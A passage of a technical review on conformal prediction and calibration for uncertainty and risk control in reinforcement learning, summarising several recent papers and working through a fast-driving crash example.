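That assumption is hard to satisfy in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes and each step depends on the last. An agent may also never observe a complete return, so Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, approximate each return by adding a few observed rewards to a remainder drawn from the learned return distribution. They also select calibration data that resemble the states and policy of interest. In two small simulated problems, the conformal intervals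 covered close to the intended 90% of returns, while intervals taken directly from learned quantiles covered too few.

An interval with the right coverage can still leave out every crash. Fast driving has a mean of 5.2, with safe trips 0.8 from the mean and crashes 15.2 from it. The interval from 4.4 to 6 covers 95% of trips, more than the required 90%, but contains no crashes. To account for crashes, an agent needs coverage above 95% and enough data to include some. Gan and colleagues' method is also limited to evaluating a fixed policy, so it doesn't yet help an agent choose a better one.

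In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) combine evidential learning with a calibration step inspired by conformal prediction. Over 25 seeds on MinAtar, their agent's best scores were higher than UA-DQN's in four of five games. But they turned off the random sticky actions, which had interfered with calibration, and did not compare the estimated uncertainties with real returns. They acknowledge that the usual coverage guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning, for instance when an agent keeps entering unfamiliar places. Prasad notes that calibrated methods like these might do better in the audit, which did not include them.

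Calibration can also correct the scale of ensemble disagreement. *UNIQ* (2026) does this for agents that learn from recorded data, because the typical size of the disagreement varies from task to task. Singh tried a separate correction for each forecast length in the robot model. It brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the correct 68%, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. Large errors, which matter most for safety, remained more common than the corrected estimates implied.

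*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the agent's behaviour instead of its return distribution. The method starts with data from a safe policy and limits how much more often a new policy may take any action. Suppose the safe policy drives fast on one trip in ten and crashes on 0.5% of all trips. A policy that drives fast four times as often should crash on about 2%. If the user accepts a 2% risk, the new policy can drive fast on up to 40% of trips, before an allowance for limited data.

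That allowance counts the next, unknown result as a possible failure. In the simplest form of conformal risk control, twenty safe trips give an estimated risk of 1/21, or about 5%, whereas a resampled ensemble would estimate zero. The guarantee requires a stationary environment, and it limits only the average risk, so any particular trip could still end in a crash. Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on answering medical questions, choosing training data and designing biological molecules, but not on a robot or a car. The method also cannot bound the risk of actions missing from the safe policy's data, so the new policy could not drive fast if the safe one never had.
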